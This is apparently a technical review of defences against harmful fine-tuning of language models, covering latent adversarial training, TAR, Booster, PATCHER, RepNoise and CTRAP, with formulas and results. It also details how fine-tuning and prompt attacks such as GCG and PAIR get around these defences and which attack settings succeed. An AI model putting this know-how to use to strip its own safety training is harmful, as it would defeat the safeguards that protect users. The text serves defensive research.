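Finding the perturbations with eight steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) takes about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training (LAT), according to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, July 2026). The paper's method reduces the computation in both the inner loop, which finds the perturbations, and the outer loop, which trains the model to resist them.

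In the outer loop, they freeze the model and train only a small correction to the features at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top (Wh + b - Rh)$$

$R$ has a few perpendicular rows of length 1, and the correction changes $h$ only along the directions of those rows. Suppose $R$ has the single row $(0.6, 0.8)$ and an attack has produced $h = (3, 4)$, so $Rh = 5$. If the trained part $Wh + b$ gives 2, the correction moves $h$ by −3 along that row, to $(1.2, 1.6)$. The trained parameters amount to at most 0.02% of the model's parameters.

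The inner loop computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a copy of the model without the 25% of feed-forward neurons that matter least to the loss, as ranked by activation times gradient. The finished perturbation is then applied to the full model.

He and colleagues tested this on language models that classify film reviews and other texts, under attacks that add a string of tokens to the text. The figures below are for film reviews.

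| Model | GCG success, undefended | GCG success, full LAT | GCG success, cheaper method | Saving in computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 33% | 31% |

The average saving is 29.6%, but the saving is smallest on the largest model, and resistance fell in every case. Random strings of tokens still fooled the Qwen classifier 38% of the time, compared with 6% after full LAT.

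The correction has to cover enough tokens, because an attack can still reach later layers through any token left uncorrected. On Pythia, the GCG attack succeeded 61% of the time when the correction applied only to the last token and 26% of the time when it applied to the last 20.

He et al. didn't test the method on chat models or against later fine-tuning. All the protection sits in a small added module, which anyone can delete from an open-weight model. The method makes more sense for a fine-tuning service, which keeps the module on its own servers, but customers' training could still change the features that the module was trained to correct.

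### Choosing the settings

**Number of steps.** Attacks on embeddings commonly use ten steps, but one may be enough. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with a single step as long as the size limit, GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps. But Kurakin and colleagues' image classifier, also trained with one-step attacks, got 73.9% of images right under the largest one-step attack and 1.5% under an attack with many steps. A developer who trains with one step should therefore test with many. The steps must also be long enough to reach the size limit together, or the limit has no effect.

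**Perturbation size.** The right size depends on the typical length of the features, so a value from one model or layer may not suit another. Xhonneux and colleagues set it as a fraction of the average embedding length, mostly between 0.05 and 0.1. Huang and colleagues' results for Vaccine show the trade-off:

| Size limit $\rho$ | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 95.0% |
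| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4% |
| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6% |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0% |

Perturbations smaller than 2 had little effect. Kurakin and colleagues found that training with perturbations of one fixed size made their classifier robust only to perturbations of that size, and they recommend choosing a new size at random for each example.

Perturbations work best at early and middle layers in nearly all of these studies, and He and colleagues found that a correction near the end of the model was ineffective. Lu and colleagues found that a penalty on features works best at the last layer, but the two results are compatible. A penalty at the last layer restrains all the layers before it, whereas a perturbation mainly trains the layers after it, and few remain near the end of the model.

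**Signs of a weak attack.** An inner loop that barely disturbs the model teaches it nothing, and the training loss will look excellent. A developer should record the loss before and after each inner loop. If the loss hardly moves from the first batch onwards, the steps or the size limit are too small. Several other checks are useful:

- Train once with random noise of the same size and once with no perturbation. If the results are as good, the attack contributes nothing. In Huang and colleagues' tests, random noise never beat gradient-based perturbations on both harmful score and accuracy.
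- Compare performance with and without the attack. Kurakin and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 76.6% on clean images to between 86% and 89% on attacked ones. The one-step attack had used the correct label, and the classifier had learned to read the label from the perturbation. Vaccine's single step also uses the correct answer, so the same thing could happen there.
- Attack the finished model with no size limit. Xhonneux and colleagues did this and broke every one of their models, as they had hoped. If an unlimited attack fails, the gradients have probably stopped being informative, and the model may be no safer than before.
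- With a surrogate, check that its perturbations still work on the full model. When He and colleagues removed 50% of the neurons instead of 25%, GCG's success rate against the trained Pythia classifier rose from 33% to 89%.

An attack can also be too strong, in which case the model starts refusing harmless requests or its loss becomes unstable. The developer should then reduce the limit on perturbation size or add more ordinary data. Casper and colleagues also kept every perturbed activation within the range of values in the current batch, so that the attack couldn't push the model into states it would never otherwise reach.

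## Adversarial training against simulated fine-tuning

A developer can simulate the attack directly, rather than imitating it indirectly by perturbing activations. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data (the inner loop), measures how much safety the copy has lost, and updates the original so that the same fine-tuning would do less damage (the outer loop). The developer does nearly all of this before anyone else can fine-tune the model, so most of these methods suit open-weight models as well as fine-tuning services.

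A real attack can take thousands of gradient steps, and the outer loop may also need thousands of updates, so simulating a full attack for each update would take too much computation. The methods differ mainly in how they avoid simulating full attacks.

### From Self-Destructing Models to TAR

The idea comes from meta-learning, which prepares a model for later training. Usually the aim is a model that learns new tasks quickly. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, reversed this and trained a model to be hard to adapt to one harmful task while remaining good at its intended one. They didn't try to make misuse impossible, only to increase the computation, data and skill it requires. (Some later methods make the whole model collapse when someone retrains it, and the next section covers them.)

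Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the approach to chat models. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), can protect a model's refusals or stop it from relearning hazardous subjects. For hazardous subjects, it works as follows:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues train the model's features on hazardous text to match fixed random vectors.
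2. In the inner loop, choose a simulated attack at random and fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps. For biosecurity there are six attacks, which differ in their data and learning rate. Some begin with harmless text and switch to hazardous text partway through.
3. Every few steps, compute the tamper-resistance loss of the copy on hazardous text that the attack doesn't use, and take its gradient.
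4. In the outer loop, average these gradients, add the gradient of a retention loss, and update the original model. Then discard the copy and start again.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights of the fine-tuned copy. An exact gradient would have to account for how a change in the original weights alters every step of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed displacement, so it takes the gradient at the copy's weights and applies it directly to the original's.

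The retention loss keeps the model useful:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the usual next-token loss on harmless text $x$. The second penalises drift in the features, much as LDIFS does, where $\theta_0$ is the model after step 1. Removing the drift penalty lowered the finished model's accuracy on a general knowledge exam from 54.9% to 49.6%.

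The choice of tamper-resistance loss matters a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had used the attacker's loss with its sign reversed, so the outer loop rewarded the model for assigning low probability to harmful text after the attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss became very high for the first few steps and then dropped quickly. They instead rewarded high entropy, where predictions spread probability over many tokens. By the end of training with this loss, the attacker's loss stayed high through all 64 steps. To protect refusals, they used the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is low when the copy still favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

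### TAR's claims and results

Tamirisa and colleagues first reported that TAR withstood 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In a revised version of the paper, released after the independent tests described in a later section, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps. For that version, they ran 26 attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two subjects, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning. They measured the model's knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

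| Accuracy on WMDP | No defence | Ordinary knowledge removal (RMU), after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

These averages make TAR look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Some attacks using LoRA or similar methods recovered knowledge, as did some using learning rates not included in TAR's training. TAR also lowered accuracy on other exam subjects by 10.6 points on average.

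The results for refusals were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the original model.

The biosecurity model could still learn from harmless fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained it on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its accuracy on hazardous biology stayed at 24.0%.

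How well TAR works depends on which attacks the developer simulates. Earlier versions failed against attackers who trained first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, and one such attack brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions back up to 63.9%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulations, accuracy after a 1,000-step version was only 24.7%. Average accuracy across all attacks also fell, from 50.2% to 31.3%. As they lengthened the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64, the attacker's loss in a 1,000-step test also stayed high for longer before it dropped.

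### Booster

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate just one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalise the progress an attacker would make with it. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ the loss on harmful ones, Booster minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda \left[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta - \epsilon \frac{g_h}{\lVert g_h \rVert}\right) \right], \qquad g_h = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$$

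The expression in square brackets is the fall in the harmful loss after a simulated step of length $\epsilon$. Each update needs three gradients: $g_s$ of the safe loss, $g_h$ of the harmful loss, and $\tilde{g}_h$ of the harmful loss after the simulated step. The combined gradient is $g_s + \lambda(g_h - \tilde{g}_h)$.

A model with a single weight $w$ shows how Booster differs from TAR. Let the harmful loss be $(w-2)^2/2$, so the attacker wants to reach $w = 2$, and let the model start at $w = 0$. A step of 0.5 towards 2 lowers the harmful loss from 2 to 1.125. Booster penalises this drop of 0.875. TAR evaluates the model only after the step and, with the simple reversed loss, trains it to make the harmful loss at that point, currently 1.125, as large as possible.

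In this example, the two objectives push the weight in opposite directions. Booster's penalty pushes it towards the attacker's goal, where little is left to learn. At $w = 1$, for instance, the same step would lower the harmful loss by only 0.375. The reversed loss pushes the weight away from that goal, because the harmful loss after the step would be higher there, reaching 6.125 at $w = -2$.

Booster relies on the safe loss to prevent the first outcome, since a model that gives safe answers must assign low probability to harmful ones. With one weight and this loss, no value of the weight satisfies both terms, but a real model has billions of weights and may be able to satisfy both by reaching a point where the harmful loss is high but its slope is gentle.

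A different problem with the reversed loss is that it has no upper limit, so training can become unstable. A high starting loss also may not delay the attacker for long. Suppose each of the attacker's steps halves the remaining distance to 2. Starting from $-2$ instead of 0 doubles the distance but adds only one step. Similarly, Tamirisa and colleagues saw the attacker's loss rise sharply at first and then drop.

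### Antibody

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents a two-stage defence. It is meant for fine-tuning services, because it also changes how the provider trains on the customer's data.

The first stage, before any customer data arrives, adds two terms to ordinary safety training. One is essentially Booster's penalty, but Nguyen and colleagues justify it differently. They argue that if the harmful loss is flat around the model's weights, harmful examples produce small gradients and have little influence on fine-tuning. They also adjust $\lambda$ at every step, setting it to zero whenever the safety gradient already flattens the harmful loss enough. The other term trains the model to keep refusing at the weights it would have after one simulated harmful step.

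Small harmful gradients can still add up over many updates, so the second stage reduces them further during the customer's job. For each example $(x_i, y_i)$ in a batch, the provider compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a standard refusal $y_r$:

$$r_i = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad \text{weight}_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

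Suppose a batch has three examples with scores of 2, 2 and $-1$, and $\tau = 1$. Their weights are about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, so the third example, for which the model favours refusal, has almost no effect. However, the weights in a batch always add to 1, so if every example is harmful, the weighting only shifts influence among them.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 1,000 school maths examples, some of which they replaced with harmful ones:

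| Harmful ratio | Plain safety training | Booster | Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.05 | 1.38 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 10.68 | 1.76 | 3.05 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 15.59 | 2.91 | 3.82 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 23.94 | 9.06 | 5.86 | 1.24 |
| 25% | 27.85 | 13.49 | 8.16 | 1.29 |

(The figures are harmful scores.)

Booster worked well up to a ratio of about 10% and then weakened, while Antibody's score hardly changed. Booster's score also rose sharply when Nguyen and colleagues trained for more epochs or at a higher learning rate. Antibody's score rose less in both cases, although it began to rise substantially at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$.

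With 20% harmful data, the average harmful score over four tasks was 33.57 for plain safety training, 19.04 for Booster and 7.04 for Antibody. Antibody's worst result was on open-ended instructions, where it scored 24.18 and Lisa scored 11.44. Harmful answers may be harder to distinguish in that task because the rest of the data also consists of long, compliant answers.

Antibody's change to Booster's penalty, the flatness term, doesn't explain its lead. On the maths task at 20%, the flatness term alone gave a harmful score of 13.02, worse than Booster's 9.06. Adding the weighting lowered the score to 4.44, and adding the refusal term lowered it to 1.24.

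### AntiDote: a network that generates attacks

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces the inner loop with a hypernetwork, a neural network whose outputs serve as weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes a layer's activations as the model processes a harmful request, and produces a LoRA adapter for that layer meant to make the model comply. One pass through the hypernetwork takes far less compute than a fine-tuning run. *AntiDote* is unrelated to Antidote, a pruning method.

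Training alternates between two phases. First, the developer freezes the model and trains the hypernetwork to produce adapters that make the model prefer harmful answers to safe ones. Then the developer freezes the hypernetwork and trains the model, through its own LoRA adapter, to prefer safe answers even with the hostile adapter attached. In the same phase, the developer also trains the model on ordinary tasks with the hostile adapter removed, using a KL penalty. Sanyal and colleagues keep the safety and ordinary-task losses separate so that the attack doesn't distort what the model learns about being useful.

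The AntiDote paper tested ten models with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on data that was 20% harmful. The average harmful score was 38.6 with plain safety training, 9.6 with Booster and 7.4 with AntiDote. On the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, the scores were 44.2, 13.5 and 9.8. AntiDote beat Booster on nine of the ten models, usually by only a few points, and did slightly worse on Aya Expanse 8B.

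The simulated attack is stronger than real fine-tuning in one respect, because the hypernetwork can tailor each attack to a single request, as activation perturbations can. But the attack is always a LoRA adapter, which makes it weaker than the attacker Sanyal and colleagues consider, who can change every weight. Training also doesn't cover attacks that the hypernetwork fails to find.

### Combining Booster with Vaccine

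Booster simulates a change in the weights and Vaccine perturbs the activations, so using them together might give the benefits of both. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues combined the two in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (September 2026). Their method, VaccineBooster, computes the safety gradient with Vaccine's perturbations in place and then adds Booster's term $\lambda(g_h - \tilde{g}_h)$.

Akram and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 examples, all harmful, and then gave it ten harmful requests. VaccineBooster's answers had the lowest average harmfulness score from OpenAI's moderation model, at 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine. But VaccineBooster refused only 20% of the requests, while Vaccine refused 30% and Booster 50%. They suggest that the Vaccine component mainly makes the content less harmful and the Booster component mainly preserves refusals.

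This is very thin evidence, as they acknowledge. With ten requests, the difference between 50% and 20% is three answers, and a second run of VaccineBooster with the same settings refused 40%. Booster's term may also have had almost no effect, because Akram and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, whereas the PATCHER researchers, discussed next, tried values from 5 to 30 for Booster and chose 10. Akram and colleagues didn't include a model with plain safety training, which would have helped to settle this.

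### PATCHER: long attacks, used many times

Most of the defences above have been developed and tested with LoRA. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a method for the harder case in which the attacker trains every weight. PATCHER, which appeared in June 2026, simulates hundreds of steps and makes this affordable by using each attack for many updates:

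1. Copy the current model and fine-tune all the copy's weights on harmful examples for 300 steps.
2. Subtract the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference, $\delta$, is the attack vector.
3. Train the original model for 1,000 updates on harmful requests with safe answers, using the same $\delta$ throughout.
4. Repeat the cycle 15 times, with a new attack on the improved model each time.

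The loss in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. The first term trains the model to give safe answers after the attack, and the second trains it to give them before. Suppose the loss on safe answers is 0.2 at the current weights and 3.0 after adding $\delta$. The combined loss is then 1.6, and 1.5 of that comes from the attacked weights, so the update mostly repairs the damage from the attack.

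Antibody's refusal term works the same way but simulates an attack of only one step. Unlike the reversed loss, the refusal loss can't fall below zero, so minimizing it doesn't require pushing a harmful loss ever higher. The harmful loss still stayed higher during simulated attacks on PATCHER's model than on a model with plain safety training, which surprised the researchers because nothing in the refusal loss directly rewards this.

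Larger values of $\alpha$ gave more resistance, but with $\alpha = 1$ the training could become unstable and leave the model incoherent.

The 15 cycles take 4,500 simulated steps for 15,000 updates of the model, whereas running a new 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million. TAR's biosecurity training used 48,000 simulated steps for 750 updates. The developer can also run the attacks on separate processors while defensive training continues with a slightly outdated vector, which gave similar protection.

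### Why long attacks and reuse might work

Each PATCHER update follows an approximation of the gradient of the safety loss after the real attack. The researchers prove two bounds on the approximation's relative error.

The first limit has two parts. One grows with the length of the real attack, and the other grows with the number of steps by which the simulated attack is shorter than the real one. A longer simulation shrinks only the second part. The first part remains because PATCHER, like TAR, treats the attack as a fixed displacement, which is the same wherever the attack starts. In the one-weight example, if each attack step halves the weight's distance from 2, moving the starting point by 1 moves the end of a ten-step attack by only about 0.001, whereas the approximation assumes that the end also moves by 1.

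The second limit is that reusing a vector for more updates adds an error proportional to the length of the attack, the number of updates and the square of the learning rate. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 1,000 updates, this added error is small unless the loss curves sharply.

Both proofs assume plain gradient descent and a real attack that uses the same harmful data as the simulation, but the experiments used a different optimiser and new data. The proofs also do not directly show how often the model will refuse, so the evidence for PATCHER comes from its experiments.

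Those tests partly agree with the theory. Simulating 50 steps gave little protection. Resistance improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps, then levelled off. The researchers suspect that beyond 300 steps the simulated attack starts to diverge from the real one because the two use different data.

Reusing each vector for longer weakened the defence. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 8.8% with a new vector every 200 updates, 11.0% with one every 500 and 18.2% with one every 1,000. PATCHER's main results use the 1,000-update setting, the least resistant of the three.

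### Results after full-parameter fine-tuning

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-1.5B and taught it to follow instructions before applying each defence. The attack then trained all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school maths problems. The harmful examples came from BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF or Toxic-DPO. PATCHER's training had used other examples from BeaverTails but none from the other two datasets.

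| Attack success rate on AdvBench | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER was the only defence that clearly helped against this attack, but the benefit shrank as the data became less familiar. With Toxic-DPO, the model still complied with 71.4% of requests, less than five percentage points below the rate with plain safety training.

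TAR's poor results partly reflect how the PATCHER researchers trained it. To match the other methods' budgets, they gave it 250 outer updates, while the model with plain safety training had 15,000 updates to learn refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues had applied TAR to a model that already refused harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B, the PATCHER researchers used TAR's published weights, and it reached 80.8% on AdvBench, compared with 90.7% for plain safety training.

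PATCHER also protected larger models less well. The BeaverTails attack's success rate on AdvBench was 33.1% for Qwen3-4B and 56.4% for Llama-3-8B.

The size of PATCHER's lead depends heavily on which model judges the answers. For the main results, Qwen3-Max graded answers from 1 to 5, and only the worst grade counted as a successful attack. PATCHER lowered the average attack success rate over three sets of requests from 51.1% to 20.9%, a cut of 59%. With four other models as judges, the cut was only 22% to 27%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades gave an average of 21.6% for plain safety training and 16.9% for PATCHER. Qwen3-Max seems to have been too strict at least sometimes, since a student who checked a sample by hand agreed with its verdict on 42 of the 54 AdvBench answers it had marked as successful attacks.

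### Attacks that differ from the simulation

The researchers also tested PATCHER against variants of the attack that it had not trained against. Qwen3-Max was again the judge, and the figures are averages over the same three sets of requests.

| Attack | Plain safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Everyday instructions instead of maths | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Learning rate five times higher | 79.9% | 64.4% |
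| Different optimiser (RMSProp) | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Preference training first (DPO, $\beta = 0.5$) | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| LoRA, standard learning rate | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| LoRA, learning rate five times higher | 67.5% | 61.0% |

(The LoRA figures are for rank 32.)

The second row is the most troubling because only the harmless part of the data changed. Replacing maths problems with Alpaca's everyday instructions doubled the attack success rate against PATCHER and removed most of its advantage. The researchers suggest that these instructions resemble the harmful examples more closely and so interfere more with what the model learned about refusing. An ordinary customer could easily supply such data.

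The LoRA results depended heavily on the learning rate. At the standard rate, plain safety training was enough to resist the attack, so a test at that setting would make almost any defence look good. At five times that rate, the attack succeeded against both models.

PATCHER's attack vectors come entirely from ordinary fine-tuning. The model's probability of giving safe answers held up well in the simulated attacks but fell substantially after about 500 steps of preference training. Preference training did more damage because it directly lowers the probability of refusals, whereas ordinary fine-tuning only raises the probability of harmful answers.

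PATCHER offered some protection against GCG and PAIR, which are prompt attacks that don't change the weights. On AdvBench, GCG succeeded 15.0% of the time against PATCHER, compared with 53.5% against plain safety training and 47.0% against LAT. PAIR succeeded 53.5% of the time against PATCHER and 55.0% against LAT.

The researchers propose simulating fine-tuning attacks with several learning rates, optimisers and losses. TAR already varies its learning rates and data, and adding one missing attack to its simulations made it far more resistant. But each new kind of attack needs its own simulated runs, which would use up some of the computation that PATCHER saves.

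## Removing harmful knowledge, or making the model fail when it is relearned

Adversarial training leaves most of a model's harmful knowledge in place and is meant to stop fine-tuning from bringing it out. A developer can instead try to remove the knowledge from a trained model, or filter it out of the pretraining data. A more drastic approach leaves the knowledge in place but modifies the model so that training it to give harmful answers also destroys its general abilities.

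### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, designed a method called RepNoise for models whose developer loses all control once the weights are out. They started from evidence that ordinary safety training mostly routes around a model's harmful features instead of deleting them, which would explain why fine-tuning brings harmful answers back so quickly. RepNoise minimises a loss with three terms:

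$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$$

The first term keeps the loss low on harmless data, including safe answers. The second raises the loss on harmful answers. The third pushes the features of harmful text towards random noise at every layer.

To measure the distance from noise, RepNoise uses maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two groups of points by how similar their members are. Let $k(a,b)$ be close to 1 for similar points and close to 0 for distant ones. If $z$ stands for the features of harmful texts and $n$ for samples of noise, the squared discrepancy is

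$$\text{mean}\,k(z,z') + \text{mean}\,k(n,n') - 2\,\text{mean}\,k(z,n)$$

Suppose each text gives only one activation and $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. Two harmful texts both give an activation of 3, and the noise samples are −1 and 1. The three means are 1, 0.57 and 0.07, so the result is 1 + 0.57 − 2(0.07) = 1.43. If training moves the two activations to −1 and 1, the result falls to zero.

A result of zero doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. In the example, one text now gives −1 and the other gives 1, so a later layer could still tell them apart. Rosati and colleagues got better evidence by training a simple classifier to recognise harmful inputs from the model's features. It was less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original, and harmful fine-tuning didn't restore its accuracy.

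### Why the noise has to reach the early layers

Training can raise a model's loss on harmful answers while changing little more than its last few layers. The features in earlier layers still contain everything needed to produce those answers, so an attacker only has to repair the end of the network. Rosati and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained without the noise term.

They also applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat with some of its 32 layers frozen, and then attacked the resulting model. The figures are average scores from a harmfulness classifier, from 0 to 1.

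| Layers frozen during RepNoise | 1,000 harmful examples | 10,000 harmful examples | 1,000 examples, double learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No defence) | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Freezing the earliest layers removed the protection completely. One result doesn't fit the others, because freezing the last layer alone led to a score of 0.67 in the largest attack, while freezing the last twelve layers, including that one, led to 0.13. RepNoise is sensitive to its settings, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

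In the main experiments, the strongest attack used 10,000 examples and a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$. It raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to 0.73 and the RepNoise model's from 0.05 to 0.12. Without the noise term, the RepNoise model's score reached 0.77. RepNoise lowered accuracy on a general knowledge exam by only one point, and the model learned harmless tasks as well as before.

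The protection extended to categories of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of the defence, as long as the examples came from the same dataset, BeaverTails. A different set of harmful questions could break it, as could higher learning rates with more data. A later section describes independent tests.

### CTRAP

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, repeated the attack on RepNoise with 500 harmful examples. The defended model's loss on harmful answers started higher than an undefended model's, but the two were close after about 400 steps. They attribute this to the model's general ability to learn, which remains after one kind of knowledge is removed and which an attacker can use to put that knowledge back.

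Their alternative, CTRAP (collapse trap), makes the general ability itself fail. They define collapse as giving the same fixed token $e$, the word "error", whatever the input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collapse}}(\theta) = -\,\text{mean}_t \log p_\theta(e \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This loss is low when the model predicts "error" at every position $t$ of an ordinary conversation. During safety training, the developer minimises

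$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

so that the model behaves normally at its current weights but is close to collapse one harmful step away. One update goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on harmful answers.
2. Take one simulated step of fine-tuning along it, with $\alpha = 0.1$, to get temporary weights.
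3. Run the temporary model on ordinary conversations, measure how improbable "error" is, and compute the gradient of that loss.
4. Multiply this gradient by $\lambda = 0.1$, add the gradient of the usual safety training loss, and update the original weights. Discard the temporary ones.

A small example shows how the trap stays hidden. Let $w$ be the distance the model has moved in the harmful direction, and let the probability of "error" be $\sigma(kw - 5)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Before an attack $w = 0$, so the probability is 0.7% for any $k$. The simulated step moves $w$ to 0.1. The collapse loss at that point is 5.0 if $k = 0$ and 3.0 if $k = 20$, so training raises $k$. With $k = 20$, the released model still seems normal, but an attacker who reaches $w = 0.5$ gets "error" 99% of the time.

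Antibody's refusal term uses the same kind of simulated step, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that it trains the resulting model to refuse, while CTRAP trains it to be useless.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-9B with LoRA on 500 harmful examples. The harmful score was 65.5 without a defence and 11.3 with CTRAP. When they used only 100 examples, the scores were 7.1 and 2.7. A sample answer from an attacked CTRAP model begins "There are no" and then repeats "error" hundreds of times.

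Yi and colleagues say that the collapse loss rises during harmful fine-tuning, but by their own definition it should fall as "error" becomes more probable. In their tests on partly harmful data, two competing defences have identical scores in every column, which looks like a copying mistake. Their method works only in a narrow range of settings. The harmful score was 2.2 with the standard step size, 8.4 with half that step size, and above 10 with five times the standard.

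### SEAM and SDD

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train the model so that progress on harmful data undoes progress on ordinary data. Their method, SEAM, compares the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, $g_h$, with the gradient on ordinary instructions, $g_b$, and minimises

$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + 0.01\,\cos(g_h, g_b)$$

The last term pushes the two gradients in opposite directions. Suppose the harmful loss has gradient $g_h = (1, 2)$ and the ordinary loss has gradient $g_b = (-2, -1)$, which gives a cosine of −0.8. An attacker who moves the weights by $-0.1\,g_h$ lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.4. The first term makes the attacker take more of these steps, which increases the damage. SEAM puts the first term on a logarithmic scale to keep it from ruining the model during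 safety training.

Computing the exact gradient of the cosine would require second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model. SEAM estimates this gradient by computing both gradients again at slightly shifted weights.

The effect of a 250-step fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7B, using 1,000 harmful examples, depended on the learning rate. At low rates, the model stayed mostly harmless and kept its abilities. At the highest rate, its average score on four general tests fell from about 51% to below 30%, close to what random guessing would score on some of them.

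Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its general score is above 30%. By this standard, one of their own attacks succeeded. When they left seven categories of harm out of SEAM's training and attacked with those at the lowest learning rate, harmfulness reached 11.7% and the general score was 49.7%. (Harmfulness was 27.1% without SEAM.)

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) needs no special loss function. The developer fine-tunes the model on about 8,000 harmful requests, each paired with a good answer to an unrelated question. A request for help with cyberbullying might be paired with a short biography of J.K. Rowling. The developer uses a text-similarity model to find and replace any answer that happens to be relevant.

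Chen and colleagues argue that harmful fine-tuning makes a model's original answers less probable, so if those answers were fluent and informative, the model should lose its general ability to write such text. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the SDD version of Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 29.3% on the general knowledge exam, down from 47.0%. But their comparison doesn't include an undefended model after the same attack, so it isn't clear how much of this drop SDD caused.

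An SDD model also gives puzzling, irrelevant answers to harmful requests before anyone attacks it. A variant puts a fixed refusal before the irrelevant answer, and Chen and colleagues report that it resists fine-tuning about as well as the original.

### Can a legitimate user spring the trap?

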